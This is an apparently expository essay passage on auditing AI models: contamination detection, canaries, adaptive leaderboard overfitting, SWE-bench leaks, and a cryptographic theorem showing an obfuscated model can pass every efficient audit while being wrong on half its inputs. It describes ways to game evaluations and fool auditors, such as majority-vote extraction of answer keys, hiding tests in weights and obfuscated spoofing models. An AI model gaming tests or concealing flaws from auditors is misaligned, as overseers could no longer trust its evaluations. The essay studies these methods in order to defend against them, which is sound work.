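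Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) measured these errors in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. They tested three leading methods on 25 models, most with known training data, and the methods gave the right verdict in 201 of 335 cases. The table shows the results of their first experiment, which used samples the size of a typical benchmark. Half of the samples came from the models' training data and half from text held out of it.

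| Method | What it compares | Right verdicts, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Suspect texts with real unseen texts of the same kind | 28 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Suspect texts with imitations written by another model | 12 |
| CoDeC | The model's confidence with and without similar texts in the prompt | 16 |

CoDeC called every sample contaminated, so it got half of them right. LLM Dataset Inference did well because the held-out half came from the same source as the training half. In later experiments without such a match, it produced false alarms. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot yet replace open records of training data.

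Image generators have the same problem. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) examined 24 generators that copied essentially none of their training images, and a standard test for copying flagged ten of them. The test checks whether generated images lie closer to the training images than other real images do, which also happens when a generator produces mostly typical images. To get a null they could justify, Majhi and Bagchi then split a pool of images at random into training and held-out halves, and reshuffled the labels to see what chance alone produces. With this null, a count of near-duplicates flagged none of the 24.

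The evidence is weaker for closed models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess missing parts of test questions. The questions were new, but the paper suggests that patterns in some of them may have helped the models guess. Such patterns could also explain a high success rate on an old test.

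### How randomness supplies a null

An auditor can limit the false-positive rate if a test's creators made a random choice before training and recorded it. For example, they could write 1,000 meaningless strings, pick one at random, and hide it in the published file as a *canary*. Later, the auditor ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss. Zhang, Das and colleagues prove that if the model did not train on the canary, the chance that it ranks among the k lowest is at most k/1,000. This is because at most k strings can have the k lowest ranks, and the creators' choice was independent of the model. So an auditor who concludes that the model trained on the canary whenever it ranks in the lowest ten has a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and doesn't need to know how the company trained its model.

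Shuffling the questions before publication works the same way, because it picks one order at random from all possible orders. Oren and colleagues urge creators of test sets to do this and to say that they have. Both methods must be set up before the test is published, and they help little if the company filters out the canary or reorders the questions.

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, used random strings already present in web text and code as canaries. These strings, such as cryptographic hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses, follow known formats, so an auditor can generate as many new ones as necessary for comparison. A model that has not trained on the document containing the original string should give that string a lower loss than the new ones only by chance. On open models with known training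 data, the method identified collections used in training, with no false positives. It could suit programming tests built from public code, but not arithmetic problems, which contain no such strings. The original string must also not appear elsewhere on the web, or the model may have learned it there.

Without randomization, an auditor has to argue that the comparison texts are good enough. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) prove that their method controls the expected share of false accusations among the documents it flags, provided that the suspect documents are exchangeable with documents known to be outside the training data. In one of their case studies, the suspects are books from 2021 or earlier and the known outsiders are books from 2023, so the assumption is doubtful for the reason Cebere and colleagues give.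 To correct for this problem, Cebere and colleagues estimate from the text alone how likely each document is to be a training text, and discount the auditor's guesses accordingly. The correction works only if the old and new texts overlap enough in style and subject and the auditor has some texts known to have been in training.

Anand compares models with one another instead. If models from other companies also complete a question correctly, the ending was probably guessable. Given the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B completed 22.6% of them closely enough to satisfy a loose matching rule. After Anand removed the problems that models from other families could roughly complete, 11.4% were left, compared with 1.6% or less for the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family. This is good evidence of something specific to Qwen2.5. But if every company trained on the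 same leaked question, the comparison would not detect the leak.

### Why a clean result proves little

A test that finds nothing may have had little chance of finding anything. Shihab and colleagues work out how that chance depends on the size of the leak. Let α be the share of test questions that leaked, and let e be the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations of the unseen scores. To detect the leak 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, an auditor needs about

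m = (2.49 / (αe))²

questions. If e is 0.5 and the test has 500 questions, the smallest leak that the auditor can expect to catch this often is 22% of the test. If e is 0.2, it is 56%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the sample sizes from the formula turned out too small in all nine of the settings that passed Shihab and colleagues' validity checks. If training on a question leaves no trace in the outputs that the auditor can see, e is zero and no number of questions is enough. And to measure e in the first place, the auditor needs questions that the model is known to have seen and comparable ones it has not, which are rarely available for a closed model.

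Later training can also hide a leak. Anand cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek built by further training the same model on a stronger model's outputs, does so only 2.6% of the time. It may have kept the benefit of the leaked questions while losing the ability to recite them, though Anand says this result is consistent with a missed leak but does not prove one.

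Some of the leaks that detection tests miss may not matter much. Oren and colleagues point to earlier work in which a test set that appeared only once in training barely changed the score. It is reasonable to hope for this when the leak is an accident, but a developer who wants to cheat could hide an encrypted copy of the test in the weights. Oren and colleagues think this would be nearly impossible to detect, even for someone who had the weights.

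### Writing the test again

An auditor who doesn't know what was in the training data can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The new problems matched the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was not noticeably harder.

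Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 questions in one set and 1,300 in the other, chance alone can produce a gap of about three points at 80% accuracy, so it can explain a two-point gap but not an eight-point one. Even the models with large gaps could do arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost six points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

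The new questions in a remade test may be harder or easier than the old ones. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* recounts a comparison by Narayanan and Kapoor in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems posted on Codeforces before September 5, 2021, but none posted later. A difference in difficulty can hardly explain a fall to zero, but a smaller gap could come from either leaked questions or a difference in difficulty. For this reason, *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark that adds questions about recent events, recommends reporting results on old and new questions separately. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models tend to score higher on multiple-choice questions that a web search turns up than on the rest, but questions that people copy around the web may also be easier.

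This ambiguity matters less if the auditor draws the new questions at random from the stated distribution, because it then affects only the explanation of the old score.

The most prominent case on closed models involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require a model to fix a real bug in public software. OpenAI released it in 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting the score, and it advised other developers to do the same. It had used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced details of the original human fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the task text and the fix when given little more than a task's number. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2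 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible because the hidden checks required details missing from the task description. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

This establishes that all three companies' models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many they had seen or how much their scores were inflated. GPT-5 could see the correct fix while asking the questions, so it could have given hints. OpenAI used a second model to check for that. The 59.4% figure in the announcement is the share of tasks found to be flawed among 138 that an earlier model had often failed, not a contamination rate. Most of the flawed tasks had checks that reject correct solutions.

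OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probe had found fewer and milder leaks. Within eight months, the best score on that test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Finding few leaks in a test therefore doesn't establish that the test grades answers correctly.

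New questions also stop being private once they are used to test a closed model. The GSM1k team had to send its problems to the companies whose models it tested. The team believed that companies do not usually train on such data, but held back a few problems in case they did.

### Learning from the score alone

Scores can leak information about a test even if its questions stay secret. The mildest case is when a developer uses the scores to choose the best of several models. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, all with a population accuracy of 80%, and tests each on the same 1,000 secret questions. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 82.5% on average. If the developer publishes only that score, it will overstate the model's accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on average.

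*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports an example involving a small model that trains on problems it generates itself. The first round of training seemed to improve the model's exam results, but the exam had been chosen using the untrained model's answers, which made that model look worse than it was. On a newly drawn exam of 2,340 programs, the gain from that round was 0.4 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Later rounds produced real gains, and accuracy on the new exam eventually rose from 8.3% to 16.7%.

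A developer who uses each score to design the next submission can do much more. Suppose an auditor keeps 1,000 yes-or-no questions secret and reports every model's exact score. The developer submits 101 useless models. Each applies its own arbitrary rule to the text of a question to answer "yes" or "no", which amounts to a coin toss. Most score within three points of 50%. The developer reverses the answers of every model that scores below 50%, which raises its score above 50%. The 101 models now average about 51.3%. The developer then submits one more model, which answers each question by a majority vote of the 101.

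This last model scores about 60%, and would score about 69% with 401 useless models instead of 101. It is right half the time on new questions, because it contains no knowledge of the subject. The developer can raise the test score without seeing any questions because each earlier score carries a little information about the answer key, and the vote combines that information. If the developer had fixed the 102 models before seeing any score, a margin of 6.4 points would have covered all of them with 95% confidence. That guarantee fails once the choice of a model depends on earlier scores, a practice called *adaptive* reuse.

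*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a defence for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the submitter's previous best by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a step of five points, almost none of the coin-tossing models would change the display, so the developer would learn almost nothing from them. For k submissions and n questions, the error in the best displayed score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k. However, submitters see only their best result so far, not how each model did.

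*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a more general method. The analyst works freely with one set of data, while a guardian keeps a second set hidden. When the analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, the guardian compares its value on the two sets. If the values roughly agree, the guardian returns the one from the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ, the guardian returns the hidden value with random noise added, but can do this only a limited number of times. In a demonstration on data with random labels, where the true accuracy was 50%, reusing an ordinary hidden set produced an apparent accuracy above 60%. With the new method, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

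The noise makes the answers depend very little on any single hidden example, so an analyst cannot combine the answers to fit a model to the hidden set. If the guardian reports exact scores, a trick like the majority vote can produce a large error after roughly n queries. With suitable noise, the guardian can answer roughly n² queries before the error becomes large.

If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can do much better in general than adding noise. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis Is Hard*, proved a limit of roughly n³ adaptive queries from n samples. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered it to roughly n², which matches what noise achieves. In the proof, each member of the population has its own encryption key, and the analyst encrypts each query's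 value for a member with that member's key. The guardian has only the keys of the n members in the sample, so it can read the query's values only for them. Accurate answers have to follow those n values, and over many queries they reveal who is in the sample. The analyst can then ask a query whose average in the sample is far from its average in the population.

A guardian with unlimited time could break the encryption, which is why the result assumes that one-way functions exist. For data with very many attributes, the limit holds even without that assumption. The analyst in the proof also knows the population and all the keys in advance, and so has no need to question the guardian. The theorems therefore rule out an efficient method that is safe against every possible analyst, but they do not show that ordinary developers do this kind of damage.

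### How much damage reuse has done

Reusing test questions seems to have done little damage on older benchmarks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other. But models that scored higher on the old tests also did better on the new ones, and the improvements of later years were even larger there. If reuse had caused the drop, those improvements should have shrunk or vanished. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

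*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of difficulty by studying more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest and the final ranking uses another part. In most competitions, the two scores were close, even after thousands of submissions. One likely reason is that competitors' models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions carry much less information than a thousand independent ones. Most competitors were also trying to build good models rather than extract the answer key.

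Those results come from settings with a fixed training set and a leaderboard open to all on equal terms. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports unequal terms at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed several of the paper's claims. If the public ranking relies on votes cast after a model's release, those votes gradually correct a score that was high by luck.

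Singh and colleagues also found that some companies had an advantage in access to data, which new votes would not correct. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open models together had received less than a third. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's extra training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a test of similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did not improve its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

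## How a model can pass every efficient check when no new cases can be drawn

Nearly every remedy for a leaked or overused test involves drawing new cases, but sometimes an auditor can't get any. The spoofing theorem of Moitra, Mossel and Sandon applies to that situation. It depends on two cryptographic assumptions and holds even if the auditor has the model's complete code.

### Code in hand, but no new inputs

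In most respects, the auditor in this theorem is much better off than a customer of a closed model. Casper and colleagues would say the auditor has white-box access and access to the training data. Anyone can check whether a given input is valid, meaning it could come from the distribution in question, but the auditor has no efficient way to produce a valid input that is not already in the training sample.

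Moitra and colleagues motivate this with a drug trial and a self-driving car. A regulator may receive a company's model of how patients respond to a drug, along with the trial records behind it, but can get more records only by running another trial. A self-driving car must handle real traffic, and the company that runs the test fleet owns most of the recordings. In either case, an outsider might recognize a genuine record but could not make one up, because an invented record would not be evidence about real patients or traffic.

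The formal definition has two parties. A data source fixes a set of valid inputs, all equally likely, and the correct answer (0 or 1) to each. A developer receives a random sample of valid inputs with their answers and returns a model. Both run in polynomial time. The developer *strongly spoofs* the correct answers if:

1. The model is right on every input in the sample.
2. With probability 1/2, the model is right on every valid input.
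3. With probability 1/2, it is right on exactly half of the valid inputs.
4. No polynomial-time algorithm that receives the model's code and the sample can tell whether the model is perfect or half right with accuracy above 2/3.

The first condition makes training error zero whether or not the developer cheats, so the auditor can't use it to tell the two cases apart. The developer tosses the coin. Without the toss, the developer would always cheat, and an auditor could be right every time by rejecting everything. The last condition covers anything an auditor might do in polynomial time, such as reading the code, running it on strings of their choice, altering it or training it further. An accuracy of 2/3 corresponds to a distinguishing advantage of 1/3.

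The theorem is that such a data source and developer exist if *indistinguishability obfuscation* and *unique signatures* both exist. It holds for training samples of any polynomial size, so the company could publish a sample a thousand times larger and still avoid detection.

### Signed inputs

The proof uses signatures to make valid inputs easy to check and hard to produce. The data source signs every input it issues, and an input without a genuine signature is invalid.

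In many signature schemes, the signer uses randomness, so a message has many valid signatures. In a unique scheme, each message has exactly one signature that passes the check for a given public key. Lysyanskaya's *Unique Signatures and Verifiable Random Functions from the DH-DDH Separation* builds such a scheme from a table of secret exponents, two for each position in an encoded version of the message. The signer starts with a public number g. At each position, the signer raises the previous result to one of the two exponents, depending on whether the encoded message has a 0 or a 1 there. The signature is the list of results.

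The numbers come from a group in which anyone given g raised to a secret exponent can check whether the signer applied that exponent correctly at a given step. Nobody knows a fast way to carry out the step without the exponent. Each step has only one correct result, so only one signature passes. Lysyanskaya's proof assumes that a somewhat stronger version of the Diffie-Hellman problem is hard in these groups. Another known scheme relies on RSA.

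A cheating developer needs only digital signatures to fool an auditor with black-box access. Suppose a valid input is a random 128-bit string x followed by the data source's signature on x, and the correct answer to every valid input is 1. The developer and the auditor both have the public key and the same 1,000 valid inputs. An honest model and a cheating model both check the signature and return an error message if it is wrong. If the signature is right, the honest model always answers 1. The cheating model answers 1 if x appears in one of the 1,000 inputs or begins with a 0, and answers 0 otherwise.

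The cheating model is wrong on practically half of all valid inputs. To see it make a mistake, the auditor has to submit a valid input from outside the sample, which requires a signature on a new string. Every other query gets the same response from both models. An auditor who could efficiently tell the two models apart could therefore forge signatures. The argument works with ordinary signatures, so it requires only that one-way functions exist.

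### Hiding the code

An auditor with the code would read the line that returns 0, so the developer has to disguise the program. Cryptographers have proved that no general-purpose obfuscator can hide everything except a program's outputs, as *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) recounts. Such an obfuscator would have been enough, because it would leave an auditor with the code no better off than one with black-box access.

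Indistinguishability obfuscation is the weaker kind that remains possible. The obfuscator rewrites a program into one that gives the same output on every input. If two programs have the same size and running time and agree on every input, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two ways of computing one polynomial, (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶ and the same expression multiplied out, which has eight terms running from 32x¹⁵y to 32xy¹⁵. The two formulas are easy to tell apart as written, but after obfuscation nobody could work out in any feasible time which one a program came from, even with both originals at hand.

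Multiplying out a formula hides how someone first wrote it, because every equivalent version ends up the same. For larger programs, though, a standard form of this kind can be too long to write down. An obfuscator instead produces a program that looks standard to any efficient observer, even though it isn't.

The guarantee covers only programs that agree everywhere. The honest and cheating models disagree on half of the valid inputs, so it does not apply to them directly. Moitra and colleagues therefore connect the two models through a chain of intermediate programs that exist only in the proof, each slightly different from the last.

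### The proof in miniature

A scheme with 100 labels, from 00 to 99, illustrates the argument. The data source signs three facts about each label: its tens digit, its units digit, and the last digit of their sum. The input for label 27 carries signatures on "tens 2", "units 7" and "sum 9". The correct answer is 1 for every label. The training sample consists of 27 and 64.

The third signature stops the auditor from combining parts of the two sample inputs into a new valid input. With only the first two signatures, the auditor could take "tens 2" from the first input and "units 4" from the second to make a valid input for 24. But 24 also needs a signature on "sum 6", and neither sample input contains one.

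The accurate model returns 1 for all 100 labels. The bad model returns 1 for exactly 50 labels (00 to 48, and 64) and 0 for the rest. Both return an error for any input without the right signatures. The developer pads the code so that both programs have the same length and running time, then obfuscates the one the coin toss selected.

We can now change the accurate model so that it also returns an error on every label with tens digit 0. We then remove the labels with tens digit 1 in the same way, and continue through every tens digit except 2 and 6, which occur in the sample. This leaves the twenty labels in the 20s and 60s. Removing every units digit except 7 and 4 leaves only 24, 27, 64 and 67, and removing every sum except 9 and 0 then eliminates 24 and 67. After these 24 removals, the program returns 1 for the two sample labels, 27 and 64, and an error for everything else.

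The same 24 removals turn the bad model into a program that also returns 1 for 27 and 64 and an error for everything else. The two final programs agree on every input, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. If an auditor can tell the original models apart, they must also be able to tell apart the versions before and after at least one of the removals.

Suppose the auditor's test accepts the accurate model at least two thirds of the time and the bad one at most one third. Going down one chain and back up the other takes 48 removals, over which the acceptance rate must change by at least 1/3 in total. So at least one removal must change the rate by 1/144 or more, ignoring a negligible difference in the middle. Spreading a difference over a chain of small changes like this is a standard technique in cryptography called a *hybrid argument*.

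Say that the removal in question is the one for tens digit 5. Call the program before this removal P and the one after it P′. They agree except on labels from 50 to 59, where P′ returns an error. A forger who has the auditor's test can use it to work out the signature on "tens 5", one bit at a time:

- To find the first bit, the forger writes a third program, Q. On labels from 50 to 59, Q looks at the signature on "tens 5" inside the input. If its first bit is 1, Q does what P does, and if it is 0, Q returns an error. On all other inputs, Q behaves like P.
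- The signature on "tens 5" is unique, so its first bit is the same in every valid input that contains it. If the bit is 1, Q agrees with P on every input. If the bit is 0, Q agrees with P′ on every input.
- The forger obfuscates Q and runs the auditor's test on the result. Obfuscation makes Q look just like whichever program it agrees with, so the test accepts Q about as often as it accepts that program. The forger repeats this with many obfuscated copies, sees whether the acceptance rate matches that of P or P′, and so learns the bit.
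- The forger does the same for the second bit, the third and all the others.

The forger can write Q without knowing the signature, because every input that matters already contains it. Reliably detecting a difference of 1/144 takes tens of thousands of runs. The forger ends up with a valid signature on "tens 5", although no label in the sample has that digit and the data source has never given the forger that signature. A secure signature scheme rules out such a forgery, so the auditor's test cannot exist.

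This argument works only if signatures are unique. If "tens 5" had several valid signatures, some beginning with 1 and some with 0, Q would accept some inputs for label 53 and reject others. Q would then agree with neither P nor P′, so the obfuscator's guarantee would not apply.

### The full construction

In the real construction, the labels are random strings x of n′ bits, and *hash functions* replace the digits. Each output bit of a hash function is 1 if a randomly chosen subset of the bits of x contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Two different strings have the same m-bit hash with probability 1/2ᵐ. There are n′ hash functions of each length from 1 to n′ bits, so some have a suitable length whatever the sample size. An input consists of x, the public key, a description of all the hash functions, and the data source's signature on every hash of x.

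The proof uses a hash length m for which the number of possible hashes, 2ᵐ, is between four and eight times the sample size. If n′ = 128 and the sample has 1,000 inputs, then m is 12. Each of the 128 hash functions then has 4,096 possible values, of which the sample uses at most 1,000. A string outside the sample shares a value with it under one hash function with probability at most 1/4, and under all 128 with probability at most (1/4)¹²⁸ = 2⁻²⁵⁶. Since there are 2¹²⁸ strings, the chance that at least one string outside the sample survives all the removals is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

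The chain from each model has at most 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 removals. The inputs carry signatures on hashes as well as on the string itself to keep the chains this short. Removing strings one by one would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, and an advantage of 1/3 spread over that many steps would be too small to detect. With about a million removals in the two chains, at least one must change the acceptance rate by roughly 3 in 10 million. Detecting that takes on the order of 10¹³ runs of the test, which is slow but polynomial. Moitra and colleagues calculate that their forger succeeds with probability at least about 1/6, far more than a secure scheme allows.

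The argument does not depend on the exact threshold of 2/3 in the definition. It applies to any test whose advantage is not negligible, although the forger would need more runs if the advantage were only 1%.

Moitra and colleagues point out that the argument works for any two obfuscated programs that agree on the sample. Instead of a model that is right half of the time, the developer could sell one that is wrong on every input outside the sample, or on a tenth of them. The auditor cannot efficiently learn anything about what the program does on valid inputs beyond its answers on the sample.

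A model can pass every efficient check even when the task is very easy. The correct answer in this case is always 1, the auditor knows this, and either the auditor or the developer could write an accurate model in one line of code. The difficulty is in establishing that somebody else's program computes this function. In an ordinary audit, inputs are often plentiful and experts have to supply the answers at great expense, whereas here the auditor knows every answer but can't draw new inputs.

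The developer can build the bad model from the sample alone, without the data source's private key, because every sample input contains the public key and the hash functions. But the developer also cannot produce a new valid input, and so could not demonstrate the model's mistakes by running it, despite knowing exactly where they are.

### How safe the assumptions are

The two assumptions are separate, and neither is proved. Jain and colleagues note that if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, one could compute a standard form for any program. Indistinguishability obfuscation would therefore exist, but signatures would also be easy to forge, so the theorem would fail.

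Obfuscation has had the more troubled history. The first mathematical candidate appeared in 2013, and for years cryptographers proposed constructions, broke them and repaired them. Many relied on new assumptions that turned out to be false. Jain and colleagues then managed to base a construction on three problems that researchers had studied for other reasons:

- Telling a set of linear equations with a few random errors from pure noise.
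- Telling true randomness from the output of a very simple generator, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- Solving a relative of the Diffie-Hellman problem in groups that come from certain elliptic curves.

If these problems are hard enough, an efficient obfuscator exists. That is a much firmer basis than Moitra and colleagues could have relied on a few years earlier. However, a large quantum computer could solve the third problem in polynomial time and could also break Lysyanskaya's signatures, so an auditor with one could break the best-supported version of the construction.

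Attempts to replace it with something that resists quantum computers have gone badly. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) reports attacks or counterexamples against all the earlier simple assumptions of this kind, and proposes a new one that avoids the known lines of attack. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, December 2025) still described all lattice-based candidates as relying on non-standard assumptions, many of them broken.

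Recent news adds a little to the uncertainty. On December 2, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). So outsiders can't tell whether the discovery has any bearing on the problems listed above. Even if it does, the theorem requires only that some secure obfuscator and some secure unique signature scheme exist, and breaking one candidate doesn't rule out the others. Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no cryptographic assumption.

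A developer would struggle to use this construction today because obfuscation with a proof of security is far too slow. PSE, a team working on an implementation, planned to obfuscate programs that take 64 or more bits of input in the third quarter of 2026, and described this as the first practical obfuscation beyond the scale of a lookup table. In the example above, the hash functions alone would take up about 17 megabytes of each input. Informal methods of scrambling code are faster but have a poor record. Jain and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which attackers broke all 97 entries before it ended.

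### What a few fresh cases do

This auditor has the model's weights and training data, which are what people usually ask for when they call for more openness about AI models. Neither helps the auditor determine whether the model generalizes. Either the developer's program from before obfuscation or a few new cases would be enough to determine that.

An auditor can beat the 2/3 limit with a single fresh case by accepting the model only if it gets the case right. A perfect model always passes, and a half-right model passes half the time, so the verdict is correct 75% of the time. The proof doesn't apply to this auditor because the fresh case contains signatures the auditor could not have computed.

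In the construction, the honest model never makes a mistake, so one wrong answer on a valid input is conclusive. The number of cases needed depends on how often the dishonest model is wrong:

| Share of unseen inputs the model gets wrong | Fresh cases for a 95% chance of catching a mistake |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In practice, even an honest developer's model makes mistakes, so an auditor would need to set a pass mark. With 20 fresh cases and a pass mark of 15 correct, a model that guesses by coin toss passes about 2% of the time, while a model with a population accuracy of 94% fails less than 0.1% of the time. With 40 cases and a pass mark of 30, the coin-tossing model passes about once in 900 attempts. Catching a fraud as crude as the theorem's therefore takes far fewer cases than measuring accuracy to within a point or two.

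The cases have to be random, and the developer must not choose them. In the example with 100 labels, a developer who offered to supply new test inputs could send only labels below 49, and the bad model would get them all right. The auditor could still be fooled after checking that all the signatures were genuine.

Fresh cases are easiest to secure before the developer receives any data. If a hospital runs the drug trial, it can pick 40 patients at random and set aside their records for the regulator, which leaves the developer with slightly less training data. If the company runs the trial itself, the regulator has to have someone independent hold those records from the start, because afterwards nobody can establish which ones the developer has seen.

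Customers eventually supply fresh cases too. Someone who buys the model in the theorem and uses it on two new valid inputs has a 75% chance of seeing a wrong answer. A customer who sees one can publish the input, and anybody can check its signatures, run the model and confirm the mistake. When a model advises on a drug, the evidence arrives more slowly because doctors must wait to see how each patient responds, and by then patients have been treated on the model's advice.

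## Spoofing without cryptography, and how far the theorems reach

The construction above needs both secure obfuscation and secure signatures, and nobody has proved that either exists. Moitra and colleagues prove a second theorem, about what they call *weak spoofing*, that needs neither but covers only auditors who have less time than the developer.

Let n be the length of an input in bits. The theorem is that, for any numbers a and b, however large, some data source and some developer, both running in polynomial time, can do the following. The developer receives nᵃ examples with their answers and returns a model that gets all of them right. The model is right on nearly every input with probability close to 1/2, and otherwise on about half of inputs. Any auditor whose running time grows no faster than nᵇ will, for infinitely many values of n, be unable to tell which of these is the case with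 accuracy above 2/3, even with the sample and the model's full code.

### A model that anyone can read

The model is a list of zeros and ones. Given an input, it uses the first few bits as a position in the list and returns the entry there. If a = 1 and the inputs are all strings of 1,024 bits, the sample has 1,024 examples. The construction then uses the first 20 bits of each input, so the list has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries.

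The data source picks a secret key at random and expands it, by a slow procedure, into the list of correct answers. The developer knows the procedure but not the key, and tosses a coin:

- On heads, the developer searches for a key that reproduces the 1,024 sample answers and expands it into a full list. A list with 15% of its entries wrong would match all 1,024 answers with a probability of about 10⁻⁷², so even a very long search will almost certainly end with a list close to the right one.
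- On tails, the developer copies the sample answers into their positions and fills the rest with coin tosses.

The tails model is right on the 1,024 entries from the sample and on about half of the other 1,047,552. That makes about 524,800 correct entries, or 50.05%.

The developer hides nothing here. The auditor can read the whole 131-kilobyte list and draw new inputs by tossing coins, but cannot work out the correct answer to any of them within the time limit. In the strong construction, the auditor knew every answer but could not draw an input. Given the correct answers to 20 random inputs, the auditor could expose the tails model as easily as before.

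Reading the list does not help because no program that runs within the auditor's time limit can tell the genuine list from coin tosses. An auditor could take a list that is either genuine or coin tosses and replace every entry outside the sample with a fresh coin toss. This turns the genuine list into the tails model and leaves a list of coin tosses still random. So an auditor who could tell the tails model from coin tosses could also tell the genuine list from coin tosses, by making the replacements first. Since no auditor can do that in time, no auditor can tell either model from coin tosses, or the two models from each other.

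Cryptographic generators also expand short keys into long strings, but those strings must look random even to attackers that run much longer than the generator. That is possible only if one-way functions exist. The weak theorem doesn't need to assume they exist because it allows the data source to run longer than the auditor.

### Two cases, one of which must be true

Moitra and colleagues also need to prove that a suitable expansion procedure exists. Complexity theorists have known since the 1960s that some problems can be solved within one polynomial time bound but not within a smaller one. But such a problem might be hard on only a few inputs, and the expansion procedure needs entries that no fast program can predict better than chance. The proof uses the *permanent* to meet this requirement.

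The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all the products that can be formed by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. A computer can find the determinant of a 20 × 20 matrix in a few thousand steps by using a shortcut that does not work for permanents. The permanent of a matrix that size is a sum of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. There are faster methods than adding them up directly, but no known method runs in polynomial time.

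Suppose first that permanents are easy to compute. Then it is also easy to count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, because a permanent can encode that count. One such count is the number of coin-toss sequences that lead a given program to answer 1. The data source can therefore compute what every short, fast program would predict for the next entry, and choose the entry to spoil those predictions.

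The programs will often disagree, so the source tracks each program's lead (right predictions minus wrong ones) and writes whichever entry gives the smaller sum of squared leads. For example, three programs might have leads of 2, −1 and 0 and now predict 1, 1 and 0. Writing 1 would change the leads to 3, 0 and −1, whose squares add up to 10. Writing 0 would change them to 1, −2 and 1, whose squares add up to 6, so the source writes 0. This choice never adds more than 3 to the sum of squares, one for each program. After a million entries the sum is at most 3 million, so no lead is above 1,732 and no program has been right more than 50.09% of the time. The source goes through all the possible keys in this way for each position in the list. The result holds even for programs that see the key and all the earlier entries.

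Now suppose that permanents are hard. Small ones are still quick to compute, so some size must lie just beyond the auditor's time limit and within the developer's. The data source finds it by climbing:

1. It starts with 1 × 1 matrices, whose permanent is their only entry.
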